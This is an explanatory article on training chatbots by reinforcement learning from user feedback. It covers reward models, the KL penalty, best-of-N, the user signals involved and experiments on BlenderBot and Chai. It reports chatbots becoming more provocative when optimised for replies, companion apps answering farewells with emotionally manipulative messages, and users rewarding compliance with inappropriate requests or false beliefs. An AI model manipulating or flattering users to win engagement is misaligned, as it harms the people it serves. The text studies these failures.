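# Training chatbots by reinforcement learning on their users' feedback

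## How chatbots are trained on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from user feedback trains a chatbot on the reactions of the people who use it. The company that runs the chatbot records what users do after a reply, such as pressing a thumbs-up, sending a heart, asking for another attempt, or coming back the next day. A user signal is any user action that the company records and treats as approval or disapproval of a reply. The company trains a second model to predict users' reactions, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies get more of the favorable ones. Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually relies on paid annotators who compare replies.

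A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so to every possible reply. In reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can improve by trial and error, a policy is a probability distribution over actions, given the current situation and everything that came before (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, 2026). A chatbot's actions are its replies, so the policy is the model itself. The reward is a number that follows an action, where higher is better, and training changes the policy to raise the average reward.

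RLHF uses a reward model, which is trained on human feedback to give any reply a score. Chess doesn't need one because its rules supply the reward when a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but there are no such rules for scoring a reply to someone who wants help wording an apology.

### The pipeline with paid annotators

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and OpenAI produced the starting model by training GPT-3 to imitate those replies, using about 13,000 prompts.

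The contractors then ranked between four and nine candidate replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with one reply ranked above the other. Annotators could instead score each reply, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people sometimes give comparisons more easily than absolute scores.

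OpenAI trained the reward model on those pairs. It is a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a reply y. The Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, connects these scores to people's choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training looks for scores that make the annotators' actual choices probable. For a pair in which the annotator chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

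$$\text{loss} = -\log P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)$$

Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 2.0 and reply B a score of 1.0. The gap of 1 implies a 73 per cent chance that an annotator picks A. If the annotator picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the annotator picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding five points to every score would leave it unchanged. Because a score therefore has no meaning by itself, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scale so that the replies written by their contractors averaged zero.

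Disagreement among annotators limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group about 70 per cent of the time. A more basic worry is that a single number may not capture people's preferences. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that the mathematics assumes stable and consistent preferences, whereas real ones drift during labelling, depend on how a question is framed and can be circular.

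With a reward model in hand, the policy can practise without a person reading each attempt. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation changes the weights in small steps so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

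Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many prompts x and over replies y that the policy generates, and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The first term rewards replies that score well. The second, the KL penalty, penalizes moving reply probabilities away from those of the starting model. KL is short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. If training raises a reply's probability from one in a thousand under the starting model to one in ten, the logarithm of the ratio is 4.6. With β at 0.1, the reply loses 0.46 points of reward.

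*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few stock replies, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model can score meaningfully. The penalty's effect in practice varies a lot. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which typically took less than a tenth of a point off the reward, and says the penalty may have been unnecessary.

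A reward model is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how well this proxy holds up as training continues. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one while scoring it with both. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training scored the policy higher than the independent one did. That gap is a sign of over-optimisation, which means training on a proxy past the point where the real goal stops improving. The test probably understates the problem, since two models trained on the same annotators' choices can share the same errors.

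Engineers save the model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. To choose between checkpoints, they can ask annotators again or, if the product is live, run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares how each group behaves.

### From game clips to public chat

RLHF took its modern form in 2017. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. Contractors took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. A reward model generalised from these choices, so people had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the program did, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

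OpenAI soon applied the idea to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) combined a reward model with a KL penalty. A companion post, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), reports that labellers were asked only to make sure that summaries were accurate. They favoured sentences copied whole from the source, so the model learned to copy. Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 by supervising labellers more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback on their work. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that was trained only by imitation. In 2022 InstructGPT extended the method to the full range of customers' requests. OpenAI's contractors preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion weights to that of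 the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

That year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, they had crowdworkers compare replies from the newest policies, added the comparisons to their dataset, and trained new reward models and policies on it. A reward model is least reliable on replies better than any in its training data, and the newest policy is the most likely to produce such replies. When the team compared two training runs on equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose data included the newer comparisons.

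All of these people were paid. In August 2022 Meta sought feedback from the public by opening BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the United States on a website with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, argued that paid crowdwork does not scale and may not reflect what real users care about. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, describe how the successor, BlenderBot 3x, learned from the conversations that followed. A reward model sorted logged replies into good and bad, and training then made the good ones more probable and the bad ones less, which is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Human evaluators rated 94.4 per cent of the new model's replies as good, up from 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers still had a large part in this, because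 the final version's reward model learned from their labels as well as the public's.

### What changes when users give the feedback

Feedback from users is attractive because users are unpaid and numerous, and they ask about what they really want to know. They also know what they meant, whereas Ouyang and colleagues concede that a contractor who reads a stranger's prompt may misjudge the intention behind it. But Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a newsletter essay on learning from feedback, ranks curated judgements from paid raters higher in quality but lower in quantity than signals from ordinary use.

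A thumbs-up rates a single reply, with no second reply to compare it to, so the Bradley-Terry loss can't be used. Xu and colleagues instead trained a classifier to estimate the chance that a person would call a given reply good. Suppose that some prompts put people in a bad mood and lower their opinion of any reply by the same amount. That amount cancels out when people compare two replies to the same prompt, but not when they rate one reply alone, so the reward model may give a reply a lower score because of its prompt.

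Reactions are also rare. In BlenderBot 3's first months, 31 per cent of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but only about 4.5 per cent of the bot's messages received one. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest replies. Members of the public get no such instructions, and their thumbs-up may mean that the reply was correct, funny or what they had hoped to hear. They may hope for a particular answer because they have a stake in it. Someone who asks about their own business plan has more reason to favour a flattering verdict than an annotator who compares two verdicts on a stranger's plan.

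Xu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on 94,428 public reactions sorted good replies from bad with 80.7 per cent accuracy, while one trained on about a quarter as many labels from paid crowdworkers (22,928) reached 88.8 per cent. The comparison favours the crowdworker labels, however, because the test counted a reply as good or bad only when three crowdworkers agreed on it. If a user disliked a reply for a reason that no outsider could see, the user's reaction was counted as wrong.

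The same team then trained a small BlenderBot against each kind of reward model. By their best reward model's scores, the share of good replies rose from 83.3 to 89.5 per cent with public reactions alone and to 90.4 per cent with crowdworker labels added, so public reactions accounted for nearly all of the gain. Measured by word overlap with replies that experts had approved or written, they accounted for only about a quarter of the gain.

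### Three arrangements

A company can train offline on logged chats. It collects conversations and users' reactions over some period, trains a new policy on that fixed dataset, tests it and releases it as an update. BlenderBot 3x, Meta AI's experiment with heart reactions and the April 2025 ChatGPT update all used this method. The policy may write new replies during training, but only a reward model, not users, scores them. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, which treated cues such as laughter in users' messages as reward, explains that offline training tends to overestimate how well untested replies would do, because it can't try them on real people. To counter this, the paper uses a KL penalty and deliberately pessimistic estimates.

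Best-of-N uses a reward model to choose among replies at serving time, without changing the chatbot's weights. The system generates N replies to each message, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Chai, a companion-chatbot app, has used this method with a reward model built from its users' behaviour, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used it with crowdworkers, usually with N at 16. Best-of-N can shift the distribution of replies away from the starting model's by a KL divergence of at most about log N, which is 2.8 for sixteen replies, and doubling N raises that limit by only 0.7. Generating the extra replies also takes more computing time. Anthropic's crowdworkers complained that these chats were slow, and the company raised their pay.

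Cursor retrains its coding assistant on users' reactions and redeploys it every few hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a full cycle takes about five hours. This speed keeps the training data on-policy, meaning that the replies and reactions come from the same version of the model that the company is updating. Reactions to an older version may concern replies that the current one would no longer give. Users' reactions to each updated version feed the next update, so a mistake in interpreting them can affect the model users get later that day.

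None of these arrangements changes the model's weights during a conversation. A thumbs-down on the third reply does not affect the weights that produce the fourth, although the user may get a new checkpoint when they return later. The word "online" has caused much of the confusion about this. Bai and colleagues called their weekly schedule "online" but noted that they trained a new model each time. Shuster and colleagues described BlenderBot 3 as learning continually but added in a footnote that "the model is not updated online". Recommendation systems can come closer to updating continuously during use. According to Interconnects, TikTok's owner ByteDance has described one that takes in users' actions as they happen and regularly copies the new weights into the live service.

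When a chatbot seems to learn something during a chat, it is usually using text in its input. The model receives the earlier messages again each time it writes a reply, and some systems also store notes. If a user mentions having a black cat, BlenderBot 3 can save the line "I have a black cat" and feed it back to the model in a later exchange, without changing any weights.

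## What users' reactions measure

A company that trains a chatbot on user feedback has to interpret a record of what users did. Some of these actions are explicit ratings, such as thumbs, hearts and stars. Others are ordinary behaviour, such as continuing a chat, retrying (asking for a fresh reply to the same message), copying text, leaving, or returning another day. The rest are written follow-ups that comment on the previous reply, such as "thanks" or "that's wrong".

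### How common, clear and delayed each signal is

Few users press the feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant. The developers pressed a thumbs button on about 0.6 per cent of turns, while an automated classifier found positive or negative sentiment in the wording of about 8 per cent. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. There were 10,337 repeated questions, 4,773 rephrased ones and 199 complaints, but only 65 presses of the dislike button.

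Written feedback is mostly negative. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, annotated 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and found feedback in 77 of them. Users repeated or rephrased a request 37 times, asked for something the reply should have included 24 times, pointed out an error 18 times with a fix and 13 times without one, and praised the reply 9 times. In an automated search of the whole collection, negative feedback outnumbered praise by about 15 to 1. The team didn't find this surprising, since a correction, unlike praise, may get the user a better answer.

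Estimates of how often people write feedback vary widely. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to GPT models. The model labelled 17 per cent negative, 1 per cent positive and 82 per cent neutral. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. Their sample is small, and they count requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, though a stricter reader might call them neutral. Automated counting also introduces errors. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had marked by hand.

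A thumbs-down shows that the user disliked a reply but not why, while a comment such as "you left out the second table" shows both. Behaviour is harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues note that people may share a reply because they like it or because they want to complain about it. They do treat it as a sign of skimming when the user's next message arrives within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the reply. They set these limits by looking at skimming that came just before users pressed the dislike button.

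Whether a user comes back is the slowest signal, and it doesn't show which reply influenced that choice. Nam and colleagues found that developers who wrote more positively during one four-week period were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next. The correlation was 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match. Meta has compared faster signals by how well they track retention, the share of users who are still active after a set number of days.

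| Signal | How common | How clear | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | Rare | Direction clear, reason missing | Seconds |
| Retrying, copying, continuing | Often more common than button presses | Often ambiguous | Seconds to minutes |
| Returning | Known for every user | Many possible causes | Days or weeks |
| Written follow-ups | More common than button presses, mostly negative | Often clear, sometimes with a reason | Until the next message |

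### Where the obvious reading fails

A user may sincerely dislike a chatbot's justified refusal to help with something dangerous, but training on that user's thumbs-down makes the chatbot more likely to comply next time. Peng and colleagues found the same problem with written feedback when they trained a reward model on 186,000 WildChat replies, using users' follow-up messages as labels. They used a language model to find complaints about justified refusals, and corrected 572 labels. On test pairs where the chatbot should refuse, their smaller reward model chose the refusal 90.4 per cent of the time with the corrections and 28.5 per cent without them. However, on pairs where the request was harmless and the chatbot should help, the corrections lowered accuracy from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent. Changing about 0.3 per cent of the labels had made the reward model much more likely to prefer refusals,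 whether or not they were justified.

A long conversation can mean that the user is enjoying it or that the chatbot keeps getting something wrong. In the pilot study in *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants said that 30.0 per cent of their conversations with follow-up prompts had failed, compared with 12.0 per cent of those with a single exchange. Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. Hard tasks probably cause both more messages and more failures, but a company that rewards length will still reward some of those failures. Length is a more plausible sign of enjoyment on a companion app such as Chai, which used continued chatting as one of its labels.

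A heart at the end of a chat may just mean goodbye. If users often sign off this way, a reward model will learn that hearts tend to follow farewells, and may give a high score to any reply that sounds like a farewell.

The absence of a signal can't count as disapproval, because a satisfied user may click nothing. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of someone who likes a reply but doesn't copy it. Some replies are also more likely than others to draw a reaction. Suppose reply A satisfies 90 per cent of its readers, and 2 per cent of those satisfied readers press thumbs-up, while reply B satisfies 60 per cent, and 5 per cent of those press it. A gets a thumbs-up from 1.8 per cent of its readers and B from 3 per cent. A reward model trained on the raw counts would score B higher, even though B satisfies fewer people.

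Peng and colleagues recover some of this silent approval from nearby messages. They counted a neutral message as positive if the user praised a reply on the same topic within two turns of it, which added about 12,000 positive examples. They checked 20 cases by hand and agreed with the positive label in 90 per cent of them. But users can also go silent when they are angry. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83 per cent of conversations ended immediately after the chatbot made a poor attempt to make amends.

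### An early experiment on BlenderBot's logs

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested what happens when a chatbot optimises for signals like these. They used 3.1 million bot messages from BlenderBot's public deployment to train a separate classifier for each signal. Each classifier predicted what the user would do next, given the conversation so far and a candidate reply. One predicted whether the user would answer at all. Others predicted whether the user would answer with at least 5 words, with at least 20 words, or with at least 5 words in a positive, non-negative or joyful tone.

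The team then applied best-of-N to logged conversations. Each time, BlenderBot generated 20 candidate replies and one of the classifiers scored them. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. A language model labelled the replies for traits such as unfriendliness, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90 per cent of the time.

| Signal optimised | Wins minus losses (percentage points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
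|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Positive answer of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful answer of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Optimising for any answer at all from the user produced the most controversial replies, possibly because provoking people makes them more likely to respond. Optimising for joy halved the share of controversial replies. Crowdworkers liked the replies optimised for the 20-word signal best, even though more of those replies were unfriendly. Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

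No live user saw the new replies, so the experiment shows which replies the classifiers favoured, but not whether people would have stayed longer. The team also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send in the conversation, but couldn't train an effective classifier for it. One reply probably has only a small effect on how long a conversation lasts.

### Whether written feedback is too noisy to learn from

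Liu and colleagues examined whether written feedback could improve a model. They labelled 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat by hand, then used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in many more. Praise was a poor guide to quality. The prompts behind praised replies were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising chatbots for complying with inappropriate requests. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of replies and were about as common among replies that drew complaints as among others, so most complaints were about ordinary failures rather than refusals.

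The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, offline on the logs. A method called KTO, which makes replies that users liked more likely and those they disliked less likely, gave mixed results. Each of the other runs used 20,000 conversations, for which GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies that the small models learned to imitate. Some of these replies took the user's complaint into account, while others answered the original prompt from scratch.

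Whether the complaints helped depended on the test. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions, and WildBench of longer and harder requests from real users. A language model graded the answers to both. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
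| Liked and disliked replies (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New replies that used the complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench, but on WildBench both models did better with random prompts and no feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints train a model to guess at unstated wishes, which can make its responses worse when the instructions are already explicit.

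Their result conflicted with an earlier one. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three models on about 8,400 replies that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the fine-tuned versions to the originals in 69 to 81.5 per cent of comparisons. But the original models had no chat training, so they might have improved from training on any decent set of chat replies.

Two years later, the same three researchers argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) that feedback had looked useless because the automated judges were at fault. They planted errors in good replies to 500 difficult prompts, for example by swapping cause and effect, and had a large and a small model revise the replies with and without simulated user feedback. The large model fixed 95.6 per cent of the errors with feedback and 86.3 per cent without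 it. The small model fixed 77.9 per cent with feedback and 42.7 per cent without it. Real complaints from logged chats raised the large model's rate from 70 to 89 per cent and the small model's from 26 to 53 per cent.

A strong language model then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. On the real chats, when only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the judge preferred it just 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. Language models also graded Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, so the scores may have missed some real improvements.

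This is a good reason to distrust the judges, but it doesn't show that training on feedback works, because the 2026 experiments only revised individual replies. The evidence is also weaker for real chats than for planted errors. A language model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its agreement with human checkers was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

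Peng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a model can learn from reactions. Their larger reward model chose correctly on 69.7 per cent of the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, a test in which a misleading style can hide the better answer. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8 per cent. On another test, RewardBench, their model scored 86.0 per cent and the best conventional model 95.1 per cent. With the same amount of data, reactions from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. Reactions clearly contain useful information, but Peng and colleagues filtered their data heavily to get these results. Several other methods train directly on written follow-ups without building a reward model.

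### Are users better judges than annotators?

The main argument that users' reactions are a better training target than annotators' choices has three premises: users know their own needs, their reactions express those needs, and annotators who follow a company's guidelines don't know what those needs are.

Users' reactions are most reliable for failures that only the user can judge. Hong and colleagues sorted 1,000 replies that had drawn negative feedback by what went wrong. Excess length or repetition accounted for 34.3 per cent, an incomplete task for 24.8 per cent, a misunderstood request for 11.5 per cent and factual errors for 11.0 per cent. The user is the best judge of whether a reply was too long or missed the point, but a much worse judge of facts, since people often ask a question because they don't know the answer.

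People can also want something in the moment that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each item in a feed, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self moves on to the next item with probability p, whatever the thoughtful self wants. If the thoughtful self stays as long as it still wants more, the average session length is

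$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term is the number of items the thoughtful self wants, and the second is the number the user views after that. Suppose q is 0.8, each wanted item is worth 2 points to the user, and viewing any item takes time worth 1 point. With p at 0.5, the user views 6 items, 5 of them wanted, and gains 4 points. If the company finds more compulsive content and p rises to 0.8, the session grows to 9 items and the user's gain falls to 1 point. At 0.9, the session would last 14 items and the user would lose 4 points, so the thoughtful self stops opening the app. Until then, the company would have seen sessions get longer.

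That model describes feeds, where the next item is already there. A chatbot user has to write another message, which leaves more time to reconsider, so the problem may be milder in chatbots. There is still some evidence of it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart. Trust was the only rating that changed significantly, and most of the changes were downward. *RLHS* (2025) compares models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. The models trained on immediate feedback scored higher on immediate satisfaction but lower on hindsight ratings and on how well the advice served the user.

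The largest body of evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's words in a way that clashed with their values, for instance by sending a message that it drafted. This last result is partly circular, because the researchers often identified such cases from the user's expressions of regret, but a thumbs-down can still only reflect harm that the user has noticed.

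Reactions follow patterns that a model can learn, which supports the second premise. Hong and colleagues trained a reward model on about 17,000 replies with explicit user feedback, and it predicted whether feedback on new replies was positive or negative with 77.2 per cent accuracy. The best of 26 general-purpose models reached 75.3 per cent. But a predictable reaction may express something other than a need, such as delight that a chatbot has broken its rules. The people who react may also differ from those who don't. Even feedback that expresses a sincere need may be no use for training a model that serves everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who gets a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They estimate that only 47.9 per cent of the feedback in their logged chats should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

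Outside annotators find it hard to tell what a user thought. Hong and colleagues asked three people with call-centre experience to guess whether users had liked a reply. They were right 66, 68 and 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), annotators' labels for the emotions in people's posts agreed poorly with the writers' own, scoring between 0 and 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Pooling annotators' ratings makes them more consistent, though a group can agree and still be wrong about the user. For user satisfaction with conversational recommendation systems, *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.30 for one annotator and 0.69 for a group.

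This premise counts against reward models as well as annotators, because a reward model is also an outsider. It has access only to the conversation, so it can learn what users in general tend to like, but not what one person privately meant. This may be why Hong and colleagues' reward model did only slightly better than the best of their human guessers. Annotators also have advantages that users lack, such as time to check facts and instructions to reward honesty.

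Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require reactions to remain a good measure once a company trains a chatbot to earn them. Pang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this. In ordinary logs, a user's answer is a reasonable sign of interest, but selecting replies to get an answer made BlenderBot more provocative. Sharma and colleagues ran a related test on one of Anthropic's reward models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that tempt a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, and used the reward model to choose among up to 32 replies to each. This barely changed the share of replies that took over the user's judgement, whereas the raw thumbs data would suggest a preference for them. The researchers didn't train a reward model on the thumbs data, so nobody knows how much worse such a model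 would have done.

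## Building a reward model from reactions on Chai's app

Pang and colleagues never showed live users the replies their classifiers chose. Chai Research had already tried a similar method on users of its companion app, Chai, as Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. People on the app talk to characters that play friends, mentors or figures from fiction, and the company wanted them to talk for longer and come back more often.

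The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an openly available language model with 6 billion weights, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. The team had found that ordinary conversation datasets led to bland replies.

### Three ways to label a reply

Chai argues in a blog post about the project that hired annotators would be expensive and biased, and that it is harder to judge whether a reply is engaging than whether it is accurate. The team therefore took its labels from the logs. Each of its three labeling rules gives a reply 1 if it counts as engaging and 0 if it doesn't.

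Under the continuation rule, a reply gets a 1 if the user sends at least K more messages after it. With K at 1, any answer from the user is enough. Under the retry rule, a reply gets a 0 if the user asks for another version and a 1 otherwise. Under the star-rating rule, a reply gets a 1 if it receives at least a chosen number of stars. The app asks users to rate about 5 per cent of replies, from one to four stars.

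Suppose a chat has five replies, and the user retries the third and leaves after the fifth. With K at 2, the first two rules and their combination give these labels:

| Reply | User messages afterwards | Retried | Continuation label | Retry label | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
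| 5 | 0 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The continuation rule is crude. Every conversation ends, so even a chat the user loved produces K bad labels. Chai's conversations averaged about 11 replies, so with K at 2 the rule marks nearly a fifth of all replies as bad. Someone who leaves for dinner also produces the same labels as someone who is bored. Much of this noise averages out over millions of chats, since outside interruptions follow good and bad replies alike.

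Goodbyes are a more serious problem because a reply that lets the user leave gracefully will usually be the last one and get a 0, while a reply that keeps the user talking gets a 1. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a study of companion apps, including Chai, in which many apps answered farewells with emotionally manipulative replies that sometimes raised engagement after the goodbye as much as 14-fold. Whatever led the apps to produce those replies, the continuation rule would give a 1 to the ones that kept users talking.

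The retry rule counts a reply as good if the user doesn't retry it, although a user who hates a reply may close the app instead. It also counts every retried reply as bad, although people may retry a decent reply to see what else the character might do. Chai reports that users retried about 20 per cent of replies. The star ratings are much more favourable, with 84.3 per cent giving four stars and only 4.7 per cent giving one or two. Either the people who rate replies are unusually happy, or many retried replies weren't bad.

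Even the rarest of these signals is plentiful on an app of this size. According to the blog post, the app's chatbots sent more than 70 million replies a day, which led to about 14 million retries, 6 million conversation endings and 700,000 star ratings. Users also rewrote about 3 per cent of replies, which Chai took as a sign of serious frustration.

### Turning the labels into scores

Irvine and colleagues used a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. Each one ends with a chatbot reply and is labelled with how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether they retried the reply, and any star rating they gave. A chat with ten replies therefore appears ten times, cut off after a different reply each time.

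The reward model was a classifier built on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The team used versions with between 124 million and 1.5 billion weights. They added a layer that takes GPT-2's internal representation of the text at its final position and outputs a probability:

$$R(\text{reply}) = P(\text{label} = 1 \mid \text{reply, conversation so far})$$

Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this number has a meaning by itself. With continuation labels and K at 2, a score of 0.8 means an estimated 80 per cent chance that the user will send at least two more messages. The classifier's input was only the last 256 tokens of the conversation, so anything much earlier couldn't affect the score. Doubling the input to 512 tokens brought no further improvement.

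### Choosing the best of N replies

The 2023 study used best-of-N at serving time, usually with N at 4. It did not update the chatbot by reinforcement learning, although Chai's blog post presents the project as RLHF. Irvine and colleagues describe best-of-N as a first step towards proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm used for InstructGPT.

A standard formula shows how far best-of-N can move the chatbot from its ordinary behaviour. Let u be the share of the chatbot's possible replies to a message, weighted by their probability, that score below the one it gives. If the chatbot gives a single random reply, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it gives the best of N, the probability density of u is $Nu^{N-1}$, which is highest near 1. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

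$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 4 this gives 1.386 − 0.750 = 0.636, and for N = 16 it gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835. The chosen reply ranks in the top quarter of the chatbot's ordinary replies 68 per cent of the time with four candidates and 99 per cent of the time with sixteen.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the formula as the exact distance, while *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two candidates tie. If a chatbot always gave the same reply, all its candidates would tie, and choosing among them would not change the chatbot, however many the reward model scored.

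Best-of-N also can't make any reply more than N times as likely. With N at 4, a manipulative reply that the chatbot would otherwise give once in a thousand times can appear at most four times in a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so a flaw in the reward model can do more damage. Meta later trained a similar classifier to predict whether users would keep chatting, and Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, judged it unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N can also over-optimise, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a similar relationship between the proxy score and the real goal under both methods.

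### What changed when users met the reward model

The team ran two kinds of A/B test. In the short test, they randomly assigned new and existing users to the chatbot with or without a reward model and compared mean conversation length over the next twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. In the long test, they measured retention over thirty days in groups of at least 10,000 new users.

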